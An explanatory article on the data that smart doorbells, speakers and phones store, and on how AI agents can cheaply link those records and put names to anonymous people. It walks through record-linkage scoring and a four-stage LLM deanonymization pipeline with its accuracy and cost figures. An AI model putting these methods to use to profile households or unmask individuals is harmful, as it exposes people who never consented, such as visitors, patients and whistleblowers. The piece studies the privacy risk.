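# AI agents and surveillance built from smart-home data

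## What does a connected home record, and who keeps it?

A connected home, or smart home, is a house or flat whose doorbell, cameras, speakers, thermostat or locks send data over the internet to the company that makes them. A doorbell camera usually sends its video of the porch to a data centre, and the owner's phone fetches it from there. A smart speaker sends a recording of the user's question to the company's computers, which work out the answer. The company therefore holds a dated log of events at the address, linked to a name because owners sign in with an account.

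Connected-home devices are numerous, though the figures come from the companies that sell them. BusinessGhana's *Almost all Amazon devices support Alexa* quotes Daniel Rausch, the Amazon executive in charge of the Alexa voice assistant, as saying at a trade show in January 2026 that the company has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices. Ring, the doorbell and camera maker that Amazon owns, has put out over 100 million cameras, if TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026) summarises its interview with him correctly. Both figures count devices rather than homes. Many households own several, and some of the 600 million must no longer be in use.

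Every record has content and metadata. The content is the picture, sound or text. The metadata describes the content by time, place, device and the people on either end. A doorbell clip's metadata might be "front door, motion, Tuesday, 10:30", which is informative even without the video.

Companies have held such records for years, but AI agents are newer. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as web search, databases or device controls. Dataconomy (2026) gives the example of Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's assistant, whose agents can call an Uber or order food. Someone could also ask an agent to work out who visits a house and why. What it could find would depend on which records exist, how long they last and who holds them.

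### Doorbell and camera video

Ring tells customers that a camera with a paid plan or a free trial stores a video when it detects motion, when somebody presses the button or when the owner opens the live picture. Without a plan, the owner can watch live but Ring stores nothing. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* found that Ring enrols each new owner in a 30-day trial, so a new camera starts out storing video. The reviewer also could not skip the question about the home address during setup.

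Ring collects other data along with the video. An older edition of Ring's *Australia Privacy Notice*, from 2020, lists the name the owner gave the device, where it is installed, details of the Wi-Fi network, and readings of motion, temperature and light. Ring's *US State Law Disclosures* add alarm events and inferences about which Ring products might interest the customer. Ring also logs what people do in its app. According to the Mozilla Foundation reviewer, when the BBC asked Ring for a copy of its data, the file showed when someone had rung the bell, when the owner had spoken to a visitor remotely and when the owner had zoomed in on a video.

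In the United States, Ring keeps video for 60 days by default, or 30 days for its 4K cameras, and owners can choose any period from one to 180 days, according to Ring's *Adjusting your video storage time*. A shorter setting applies only to videos recorded after the change. Periodic still pictures have a separate storage period of 7 to 14 days.

Without a subscription, most current Google Nest cameras keep short clips of events for three or six hours, depending on the model. Google's two paid plans keep them for 30 or 60 days, and the more expensive one also keeps ten days of continuous video from most wired cameras.

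These periods describe how long the owner can see the video, but a copy can last longer, as a criminal case in early 2026 showed. Nancy Guthrie, who disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, had a Nest doorbell camera but no subscription, and the local sheriff at first said that no video existed. The FBI then released footage of a masked person at the door, which its director said had come from "residual data located in backend systems". Riddle and Liedtke (2026), in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*, could not get Google to explain how the footage was recovered. A Consumer Reports specialist told them that Google routinely purges such footage, but that it remains recoverable until new data overwrites it. Android Authority adds that Google does not publish how long raw camera data may survive on its servers. One case doesn't show how often this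 happens, but it does show that a three-hour limit on viewing doesn't guarantee the video is gone after three hours.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Whether the company can watch a stored video therefore depends on who holds the key. Ring encrypts video by default both in transit (on its way to the data centre) and at rest (in storage there), according to its *Crittografia con distruzione della chiave* (2026). This protects the video from eavesdroppers and anyone who steals a disk, but Ring can still read it while it has the keys. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's own devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the content. Ring offers this as an option, but users who choose it lose features such as person detection and video search. In August, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*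 that a newer scheme called Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which relies on destroying the key, is to become the default worldwide.

### Voice recordings and transcripts

Amazon says its smart speakers check sound on the device for the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa", and send nothing until they find a match. The speaker then streams the audio to Amazon, where a more powerful system checks for the word again and cuts the stream if the first match was wrong. If the second check confirms the word, Amazon's computers turn the speech into a text transcript and act on it. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* acknowledge that mistakes happen, for instance when someone says "Alex" or when a radio presenter says "Alexa".

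Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible speakers, which lets a person continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the system sometimes treats a remark to someone else in the room as a request.

Amazon keeps both the audio and the transcripts of Alexa requests. Customers can sort them by date, device and household profile, which suggests what metadata Amazon stores with them. Amazon deletes them automatically after 3 or 18 months only if the customer chooses that setting. Customers can also tell Amazon not to save audio, but the transcripts still stay until a conversation has been inactive for 30 days, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Even after a customer deletes a request, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response, products the customer searched for, reminders and messages.

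By default, Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, saves a signed-in user's requests for 18 months and then deletes them, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. The user can instead choose 3 months, 36 months or no deletion. If the user turns the history off, Google still keeps requests for up to 24 hours. Google saves transcripts by default, but saves audio only if the user has agreed to a separate setting.

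Amazon and Google also collect household data without voice commands. If someone turns up an Alexa-linked thermostat by hand, Amazon may receive the new temperature. Google collects motion, light, humidity and smoke readings from its own devices, along with technical details such as the home's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection.

### Location history

A phone works out its location from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and it is usually the source of the fullest log of a person's movements. Google's version of this log is Timeline, a Google Maps feature that reconstructs visits and routes for people who switch it on. Google used to keep this data on its servers, but the phone now stores it, as Android Authority confirms, and the phone's auto-delete setting determines for how long. Users who want to move the data to a new phone can have Google store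 an encrypted backup, but they must turn auto-delete off first, so the history keeps growing.

Since Timeline moved onto the phone, Google no longer holds its most detailed location log, at least for users without a backup. But it still has other information about where people are. According to an older Google page, other activity records can include a device's general area and IP address. Google also lists the home and work addresses in a user's account among the data used by Gemini for Home. Amazon's Alexa app also requests the phone's location for weather, traffic and reminders, and uses Bluetooth to detect whether the phone is near a speaker.

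Other apps on the phone may also have permission to read its location, and some share that location with data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it. A broker doesn't need a contract with the people whose data it holds, and they may never have heard of the company.

### Messages

The company that holds a record of someone's messages often cannot read the text. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so the text is readable on the phones at each end but not on the company's servers as it passes through. The servers still handle metadata, including where to deliver each message. Google encrypts Gmail in transit and at rest but holds the keys to ordinary messages, and the mail stays in the account until the user deletes it.

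Home assistants create additional copies of people's messages. Messages between Alexa users pass through Amazon's cloud, which converts speech to text and back, and if one person removes a conversation from their list, the other person's copy remains. Alexa+ users can link an outside email account so that the assistant can draft and send mail. Amazon then stores content from the emails, such as contacts and upcoming events. Alexa can also read out phone notifications, including those from some messaging apps, and Amazon keeps these for what it calls a limited time. If a notification shows the text of an encrypted message, having Alexa read it aloud puts that text on a server, which the encryption was meant to prevent.

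Call and text records can also move within one company. In some regions, when an adult switches to Gemini apps, Google may import their calling or texting history from one activity log into another (Google, 2026).

### Which companies hold several kinds

Amazon and Google come closest to holding all four kinds of record. Amazon has video from Ring and Blink cameras, and voice requests, some location data and some messages from Alexa. Ring customers have a separate Ring account, which they can link to their Amazon account. Google has Nest cameras and thermostats, Google Home speakers, Android, Maps and Gmail, and a customer can use one Google Account for all of them. Google says it uses different storage systems for different home devices, but the account name is the same in each, which makes the records much easier to match.

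Apple makes the iPhone and runs iMessage, the Siri assistant and iCloud, which can store clips from other makers' home cameras. Meta has few products in the home but handles a great deal of conversation through WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Samsung makes phones, televisions and kitchen appliances and connects them through its SmartThings service.

### People who never agreed

The owner of a smart doorbell has accepted its terms, but the couriers, neighbours and children's friends it records have not. The companies leave it to the owner to inform these people or get their consent. In its 2020 notice, Ring makes the owner "solely responsible" for obeying the law and suggests that this may mean putting up a sign. Google tells Nest owners that they may need visitors' explicit consent. Neither company describes any check on whether owners comply.

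Ring's face-recognition feature, Familiar Faces, recognises people whom the owner has named, and it has to scan everyone else's face to do so. Ring (2025) confirmed in written answers, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the scanning happens in the cloud. It also said that it removes an unnamed person's profile if the camera does not see that person again within the owner's video storage period. Under the usual settings, the profile of a courier who comes once would be kept for a month or two. Someone who visits every week would never go unseen long enough for the rule to apply. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, that a proposed class action accuses Ring of collecting visitors' facial data without consent.

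Smart speakers also pick up guests' voices. Google stores transcripts of unidentified guests' requests temporarily so it can fix faults, and does not train its AI models on them.

### One household on a Tuesday

The Hallorans are an invented family in Columbus, Ohio. Denise holds the Amazon and Ring accounts, and her husband Greg holds the Google account. Their daughter Beth is sixteen, and Greg's mother, Irene, lives with them. They have a 2K Ring doorbell with a paid plan, an Alexa speaker in the kitchen and a Nest thermostat that Denise has linked to Alexa. Nobody has changed the default storage settings.

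| Time | Event | Record | Holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:40 | Greg turns up the thermostat by hand | New temperature setting | Google, and Amazon through the link | Google: until Greg deletes his account; Amazon: until Denise deletes it |
| 7:15 | Denise asks Alexa to put ibuprofen on the shopping list | Audio, transcript, list entry | Amazon | Until Denise deletes them |
| 7:50 | Beth leaves for school as Walt, a neighbour, walks past with his dog | Video of both | Ring | 60 days |
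| 8:05 | Greg drives to work with Timeline on | Route and stops | Greg's phone; Google too, if he uses backup | Depends on the phone's auto-delete setting |
| 10:30 | Joan, a physical therapist, rings the bell to see Irene | Video, log of the button press | Ring | Video: 60 days |
| 12:20 | Denise asks Irene on WhatsApp how it went | Message text; delivery metadata | Text: the two phones; metadata: Meta | Text: until they delete it |
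| 15:40 | The clinic emails Greg about Irene's next appointment | Whole email | Google (Gmail) | Until Greg deletes it |
| 18:30 | The speaker mistakes a word at dinner for "Alexa" | Snatch of conversation, transcript | Amazon | Until Denise deletes them |
| 21:10 | Denise replays Joan's visit and zooms in | Log of the zoom | Ring | The video storage setting does not cover it |

No single row shows that Irene is having treatment at home. To learn that from the records, someone would have to match the 10:30 video with the clinic's email. This is called record linkage, which means deciding whether entries in two datasets concern the same person, household or vehicle. Joan appears in the video without a name, and working out who she is would be re-identification, or attaching a real identity to data from which names were removed or withheld. For now, Ring has the video and Google has the email.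 If Greg links his inbox to Alexa so that it can send his mail, Amazon, which owns Ring, may store the appointment as well. The video and the appointment would then be held within one corporate group.

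## What does an AI agent change about combining records?

Someone with access to the Hallorans' doorbell video and Greg's email could work out in an hour or so that Irene is having treatment at home. Doing the same for every household in Columbus would take hundreds of thousands of hours, and no police force or company has the staff for that. AI agents reduce the labor required. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) make this argument about anonymous online profiles in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They used agents to trace such profiles to real people. A skilled investigator would have spotted the same clues, so the agents mainly reduced the effort of looking for them.

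### Why most stored records went unread

Records from different sources rarely share an identifier. For example, Ring files a video under a camera and a time, while Google files an email under an address. Names often don't solve this, because people write them differently. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) gives the example of a John A Smith, aged 16, on one list and a J H Smith, aged 17, at the same address on another. A human reader would guess that they are the same person, but a program looking for identical text would not match them.

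Video is harder still, because nobody can search it by keyword until a person or a program has described what it shows. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI gathered "thousands of hours" of surveillance video, according to Oliver and Kugler (2022). At normal speed, one FBI agent working 50 hours a week would need 20 weeks to watch each thousand hours.

Matching records used to take many clerks, even when the records were tidy paper forms. In 1990 the US Census Bureau had to match its census against a follow-up survey of the same districts. Winkler reports that the work would have taken an estimated 3,000 people three months, and that matching software cut this to 200 people for six weeks. The software reduced the labour thirtyfold, decades before language models. The bureau still needed the 200 people to find the first names and ages missing from some forms, sometimes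 by visiting the home.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection records have when nothing forbids finding and combining them but doing so takes too much work. A 1989 U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, made the phrase well known. A CBS correspondent and a journalists' group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had defence contracts and, according to a state commission, ties to organised crime. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect, since any arrests and convictions were already on public record somewhere.

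The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between papers that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and one computerised summary of them all. It reasoned that a compilation can affect a person's privacy more than its separate parts do. But the Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and it expressly set aside the question of what the Constitution protects. The decision protected Medico from strangers, but the FBI, which had compiled the file, kept it and could go on sharing it with other agencies.

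Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to quantify this kind of protection. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, and joked that doing the same in the eighteenth century would have required a very small constable hiding in the suspect's coach. Bankston and Soltani calculated what each way of following someone would cost a federal agency. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, based on yearly pay and benefits of about $131,000 and 2,600 working hours.

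| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $70,560 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car, with two agents following | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Device that imitates a phone mast, with two agents following | $105 | $70,560 |
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
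| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

The phone companies' prices date from 2009. The cost of tracking drops sharply when law enforcement agents no longer have to be on duty the whole time. They must still follow a beeper by car, but two people can fit a GPS device in an hour and remove it in another. Bankston and Soltani proposed that if a new technique costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one, courts should treat it as an invasion of privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

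Their figures cover only the cost of collecting the locations, not analyzing them. That omission hardly matters when the tracking takes five cars, but with GPS, an analyst who spends five hours on the results costs $250, more than the whole month of tracking. When collection is this cheap, most of the expense is in reading the results, and AI agents reduce that expense.

### How the joining works, step by step

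Suppose an investigator has obtained Greg's email and Ring's videos of the Hallorans' porch, and asks an AI agent to find out who visits the house and why.

The agent first needs the records in searchable form. Older software could already turn speech into text and label a clip "person" or "vehicle". A language model that accepts images can write a fuller description, such as "woman in a blue tunic with a shoulder bag rings the bell; an older woman lets her in". The investigator can then search the clips by what happened in them.

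Next the agent extracts names, number plates, times and places, and puts them into rows. Specialised programs have done this for years. Police licence plate readers, for example, use cameras to log the plate, time and place of each passing vehicle. A general language model is more flexible, and can work out from the date of the clinic's email which day "next Tuesday, same time" refers to. But it isn't always better. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which seven chatbots did about 25% worse than programs trained for the job at picking out names and technical terms from posts about cybersecurity. The best known of the seven was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

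The next step is to find candidate matches. Comparing two files of 100,000 records each would mean checking ten billion possible pairs, too many to study closely. The traditional shortcut, called blocking, is to compare only records that share something basic, such as a surname or date of birth, but a doorbell video has neither. The agent can instead use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so the agent can look for emails whose numbers are close to those of "health worker visits older woman" and keep the ones that mention a Tuesday morning.

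Once the agent has a shortlist, it has to decide how well each candidate matches. Older systems compute a score from fixed fields. In a well-known attack from the 2000s, for example, researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The ratings were already in tables, and the program chose the profile with the best score. A language model can compare two untidy records and assess whether their details fit together. When Lermen and colleagues matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, this step produced most of the improvement over the older method.

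Ordinary database software can build a timeline from the accepted matches once the event times are in one format. The language model adds a written account of what the events mean, which saves the reader time but can make a doubtful link look settled.

The last step is to go back for missing information, which is where an agent differs most from a fixed program. Many agents work in a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model writes down what information it needs, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. In the Hallorans' case, the agent might notice that one visit doesn't establish a pattern. Ring keeps their video for 60 days, so the agent could check the eight previous Tuesdays for the same woman. If she appears on six of them, it could search Greg's inbox for what happened just before the first of those visits. Without an agent, a human analyst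 would have to think of each search and run it.

Language models help more with messy records than with tidy ones. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares a language-model method called EnsembleLink with established software on several matching tasks. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches that are found). On North Carolina voter records where people had changed address, EnsembleLink scored 97.5% and Splink, a free program from the UK's Ministry of Justice, scored 97.4%. On deliberately difficult pairs of records from five fields, the scores were 83.2% and 66.3%. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) also notes that simple methods remain competitive on many standard datasets and that language models cost more to run. So a company joining two customer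 lists gains almost nothing from a language model. Household records, which include video clips, emails and fragments of speech, look much more like the difficult pairs.

### How to weigh a match

The standard way to score a match goes back to 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, put existing practice on a mathematical footing. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* gives the modern form:

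M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁ / u₁) + log₂(m₂ / u₂) + …

M is the match weight, the total evidence that two records concern the same person. λ (lambda) is the probability that they do before anyone compares them. Each later term covers one attribute, such as a surname or date of birth. In each of those terms, m is the probability of the observed comparison result if the records belong to the same person, and u is its probability if they belong to different people. Dates of birth might agree in 98% of true matches, with typing errors accounting for the rest, so m would be 0.98. Two strangers might share a particular surname one time in 200, so u for that surname would be 0.005. A rarer surname has a lower u, so agreement on it is stronger evidence of a match.

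The formula uses logarithms to base 2, so each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 90% and 7 means about 99%. Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. The program links pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one. A person examines the pairs in between, which Fellegi and Sunter warned would be expensive.

Joan, the physical therapist on the Hallorans' doorstep, is not named in the video. Suppose the investigator has a photograph of every resident of Columbus, treated here as a city of exactly one million people, and a program compares Joan's face with all of them. If the program never misses the right person and wrongly matches only 1 person in 100,000, it returns Joan and 10 other people. Anyone picked at random from those 11 has a 9% chance of being the woman at the door.

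The clinic's email suggests that the visitor works in health care and makes home visits. Suppose 1 resident in 50 does such work, and that this has nothing to do with what people look like. Of the 10 false candidates, an average of 0.2 will remain. The formula gives the same answer:

| Evidence | Weight added | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| One resident in a million, before any comparison | −19.9 | 0.0001% |
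| Face matches (m = 1, u = 1/100,000) | +16.6 | 9% |
| Does home visits (m = 1, u = 1/50) | +5.6 | 83% |

Neither clue identifies Joan by itself, but together they make one candidate the likely answer. A harmless-looking detail in a second database can therefore help identify someone when it is combined with the first.

The 83% depends on Joan being among the million. If there is a 50% chance that she lives outside the city and has no photograph in the collection, the figure falls to 71%. Lermen and colleagues also point out that when the right person is unlikely to be in the database, almost any answer is likely to be wrong.

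### How the sum goes wrong

The calculation also assumes that the two attributes are independent, meaning that among people who aren't Joan, matching on one doesn't make matching on the other more likely. Suppose the investigator used Joan's sex and approximate age instead of her job, and that 1 resident in 50 fits this description too. The face program is most likely to confuse Joan with women of about her age, so perhaps half of the 10 false candidates also match her sex and approximate age. That leaves 5 false candidates instead of 0.2. The true probability is then 1 in 6, or 17%, but the software still displays 83%.

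Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns users about correlated pairs such as city and postcode, or gender and first name, where one value largely predicts the other. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which accounting for correlation improved accuracy when the attributes distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. Correlation is therefore a particular problem for household records, which contain plenty of weak clues (a coat, a time of day, a type of car) and few strong ones like a date of birth.

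Copies can create the same problem. If Greg links his inbox to Alexa, the clinic's appointment may exist in both Gmail and Amazon's records. An agent that finds both might count them as two pieces of evidence, when one is a copy of the other. Any mistake by the clinic would then seem independently confirmed.

An early mistake can be worse, because an agent uses what it has found to decide where to look next. If it settles on one of the lookalikes, a hospice nurse named Carol, it searches for her employer, her car and her usual rounds. Everything it finds is true of Carol, but none of it tests whether she was ever at the Hallorans' door. The finished timeline then suggests that Irene is dying. Smaller errors also build up along a chain. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and depends on the one before, a chain of five is entirely right 77% of the time and a chain of ten only 60%.

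### The cost of 10,000 profiles

Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to run an agent that puts names to anonymous profiles. At that rate, running the agent on 10,000 profiles would cost $10,000 to $40,000. They say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but give no exact figure. If each profile took three hours, at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, doing the work by hand would cost $1.5 million and occupy eleven or twelve investigators for a year.

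| Way of processing 10,000 profiles | Cost |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | $10,000 to $40,000 |
| Agent, with ten minutes of human checking per profile | $93,000 to $123,000 |
| By hand, one hour per profile | $500,000 |
| By hand, three hours per profile | $1.5 million |

The comparison assumes the agent and the investigator are equally accurate. The $1 to $4 covers searching the web about people who had written text online, but not analysing video, obtaining the records or paying anyone to build the system. The $50 wage is more than a decade old, and a higher wage would make the human work more expensive.

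On these figures, the agent alone is 38 to 150 times cheaper than three hours of human work. With a person checking every answer, it is 12 to 16 times cheaper. If the human work took only one hour per profile, the agent with checking would be four or five times cheaper, which is below the tenfold drop that Bankston and Soltani proposed as a warning sign for location tracking. The agent is cheaper under all these assumptions, but how much it saves depends heavily on how much checking the organisation does.

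### Is access the real bottleneck?

The main obstacle to combining records may have been access rather than analysis. Ring has the Hallorans' video and Google has their email, and better reasoning won't help a stranger who can get neither. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the UK ministry already links people's records across prisons, probation and the courts. Because the ministry had access to orderly records, it could link them with Splink, older software that uses the Fellegi–Sunter formula and no language model.

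Palmieri and colleagues take the opposite view of open-source intelligence, which means investigation using information that is public or for sale. They write that access to this information has never been greater, and that the difficulty is processing and checking it all. Private doorbell video isn't open-source material, so their point doesn't transfer directly to the home. But it does apply to anyone who already has the records, such as the company that stores them, a police force with footage from a whole street, or a thief who has taken over an account. The FBI, for example, already had thousands of hours of riot video, but people or software still had to go through it.

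Agents also make access to data more useful, because they can analyse more of it than people have time to. A detective who has time to watch ten hours of video has little reason to request a thousand, unless an agent can review it. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that agents let outsiders see into people's homes, but weakest where an organisation holds more data than its staff can read.

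There isn't much evidence yet about how widely people use agents for investigation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Software-related tools made up 67% of them and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. These figures show no sign of rapid growth in investigative use, but they wouldn't include private systems inside a police force or technology company.

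Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies on how well AI agents investigate, 48 of which they considered closely relevant. The agents in these studies can choose search tools, follow up leads and record how the people and places they find are connected. Researchers have tested collection and analysis far more than verification. More than twenty studies mention hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source investigation system. The rate was 4% on a private, carefully prepared dataset, and the system failed to finish 11% of its tasks.

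Results also depend on the test. In one study, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. In another, which imitated the daily work of security analysts, no model produced acceptable profiles of complex attackers. The reviewers also found that researchers had tested their agents only on genuine material, although people can plant false information. In one experiment, ten professional threat hunters judged fake reports to be real about as often as authentic ones. A forged email from a clinic could similarly mislead an agent investigating a household.

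Most of these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and their error rates are probably out of date because models have improved so much since then, but the gap in testing remains. For now, Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI systems collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying it. In the example of 10,000 profiles, ten minutes of checking per profile costs $83,000, at least twice as much as running the agent. An organisation that adopted agents to save money would have an obvious reason to skip the checking.

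## How reliably can AI identify the person behind a record?

If an organisation skips the checking, it matters a lot how often its agent is right. Precision and recall, the two measures defined in the last section, usually trade off against each other. An agent that always guesses finds more of the right people than one that answers only when it is nearly certain, but it also names more wrong ones. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the matching precision figure.

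It is also easier to show that a record is unique than to name the person behind it. Most of the older research measured uniqueness, and researchers have only recently had agents that can also search for the person's name.

### Research before AI agents

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out about 87% of the US population (cited in Wen and Li, *AgentDoxx*, 2026). This is possible because two sexes and 365 birthdays over 80 years give about 58,000 combinations, and most American postcodes have far fewer residents than that. To get from a unique combination to a name, someone still needs a second list that contains both, such as an electoral roll.

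The Netflix attack mentioned in the last section, which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008, worked because few people watch the same unusual films at the same time. Their program gave more weight to rarely rated films and accepted a match only if the best candidate was well ahead of the second best. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues reran the method on random samples of 1,000 Netflix users. To make the clues unreliable, they changed half the ratings by a star and moved dates by up to three weeks. The method still picked the right user about 98% of the time when it had eight ratings, but its accuracy fell to between 56% and 60%, depending on its settings, when it had only two.

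Location is even more distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that knowing four places and times was enough to single out 95% of them. Few people live in the same area, and hardly any of those also share a workplace, a supermarket and the hours they visit each.

Names were much harder to get. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes how, in 2007, John Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of their GPS data. He worked out where each driver probably lived and looked the address up in a free online directory. This gave the right name for about 5% of the drivers. The software that turned coordinates into addresses was poor, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses the drivers had given.

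Language models can also use ordinary writing to help identify people. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues had them infer facts such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and it cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and worked 240 times as fast. The models could infer these facts because people mention details in passing, such as a local junction or a school year, that narrow down who they are.

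Knowing someone's city, income and sex doesn't identify them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that collect a pseudonymous account's posts and extract personal details from them. According to Lermen and colleagues, it got 85% to 92% of the details right, but Du's team searched LinkedIn manually to check whether those details led to a real person.

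### How the Lermen method works

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues automated the search for the person too. Their clearest test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. For each profile, a four-stage system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the match.

In the first stage, extract, a language model condenses all of a user's posts into a short biography covering things like jobs, places and interests. The second, search, turns each biography into an embedding, the list of numbers described in the last section, and picks the 100 forum accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. In the third, reason, a fairly cheap model reads those 100 biographies and either chooses the most likely match or declines to answer. GPT-5.2, a stronger and more expensive model, then makes just one comparison per person, between the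 LinkedIn profile and the chosen account. In the last stage, calibrate, the system gives each answer a confidence score, and the researchers drop all answers below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off improves precision but lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
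| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Full method | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Embedding search finds people who resemble each other, such as two database engineers in Denver. Determining which of them wrote the posts requires reading the details. This step matters most when the researchers allow only one wrong answer in a hundred.

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% slightly overstates the advantage of language models, which help most when the clues are few or untidy. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for tables of ratings, and Lermen's team had to adapt it to 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages. Ko's rerun shows that the old method works well on ratings. Ko and colleagues also gave the Netflix task to agents with only general instructions. With eight ratings, GPT-5 reached 99%, which left almost no room for improvement. With two, it reached 79%, well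 above the old method, but Claude 4.5 averaged only 53% and its results varied widely between samples.

A bigger crowd makes the task harder, though more slowly than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of candidates, and each tenfold increase in N lowers the result by about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million candidates, the size of the imaginary Columbus in the last section, and 27% for 100 million. Both figures are extrapolations, because the largest pool in the test had 89,000 candidates.

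### How many people the agent named

An investigator often has no list of candidates, so Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent profiles with the identifying details removed and let it search the web for each person. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. As noted earlier, this cost $1 to $4 per person. In a version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they also report that the agent took only minutes per person on a set of interview transcripts.

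The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users. The Hacker News figures below for wrong and missing answers are calculated from the reported precision.

| Whose posts | People | Correctly named | Wrongly named | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | about 25 | about 87 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |

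The academics were fairly easy to find but easy to confuse with one another. The people asking for career advice mostly wrote about generic software topics, so there was little to search for once their employers' names were removed.

People who reveal more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers tried to match the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community, using only the films they mentioned and what they thought of them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

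### How the researchers knew the right answers

It is hard to test whether an agent can identify anonymous people, because nobody can confirm the answer. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with Hacker News users who had identified themselves by linking to their LinkedIn profiles in their forum biographies. A language model removed names, links and account handles and obscured the names of distinctive projects, and the system then had to match the forum accounts to the LinkedIn profiles. In some Reddit tests, the researchers split each user's account in two and had the system match the halves. In the hardest version, they left a year's gap between the halves, and the system still matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

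The researchers acknowledge that both approaches may overstate how often identification would succeed in the real world. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't hiding, and may freely mention an old job, a city and a conference talk. A whistleblower would leave those details out, so removing names from an open person's writing doesn't make it like a whistleblower's. People may also behave differently on two separate sites than in two parts of the same site.

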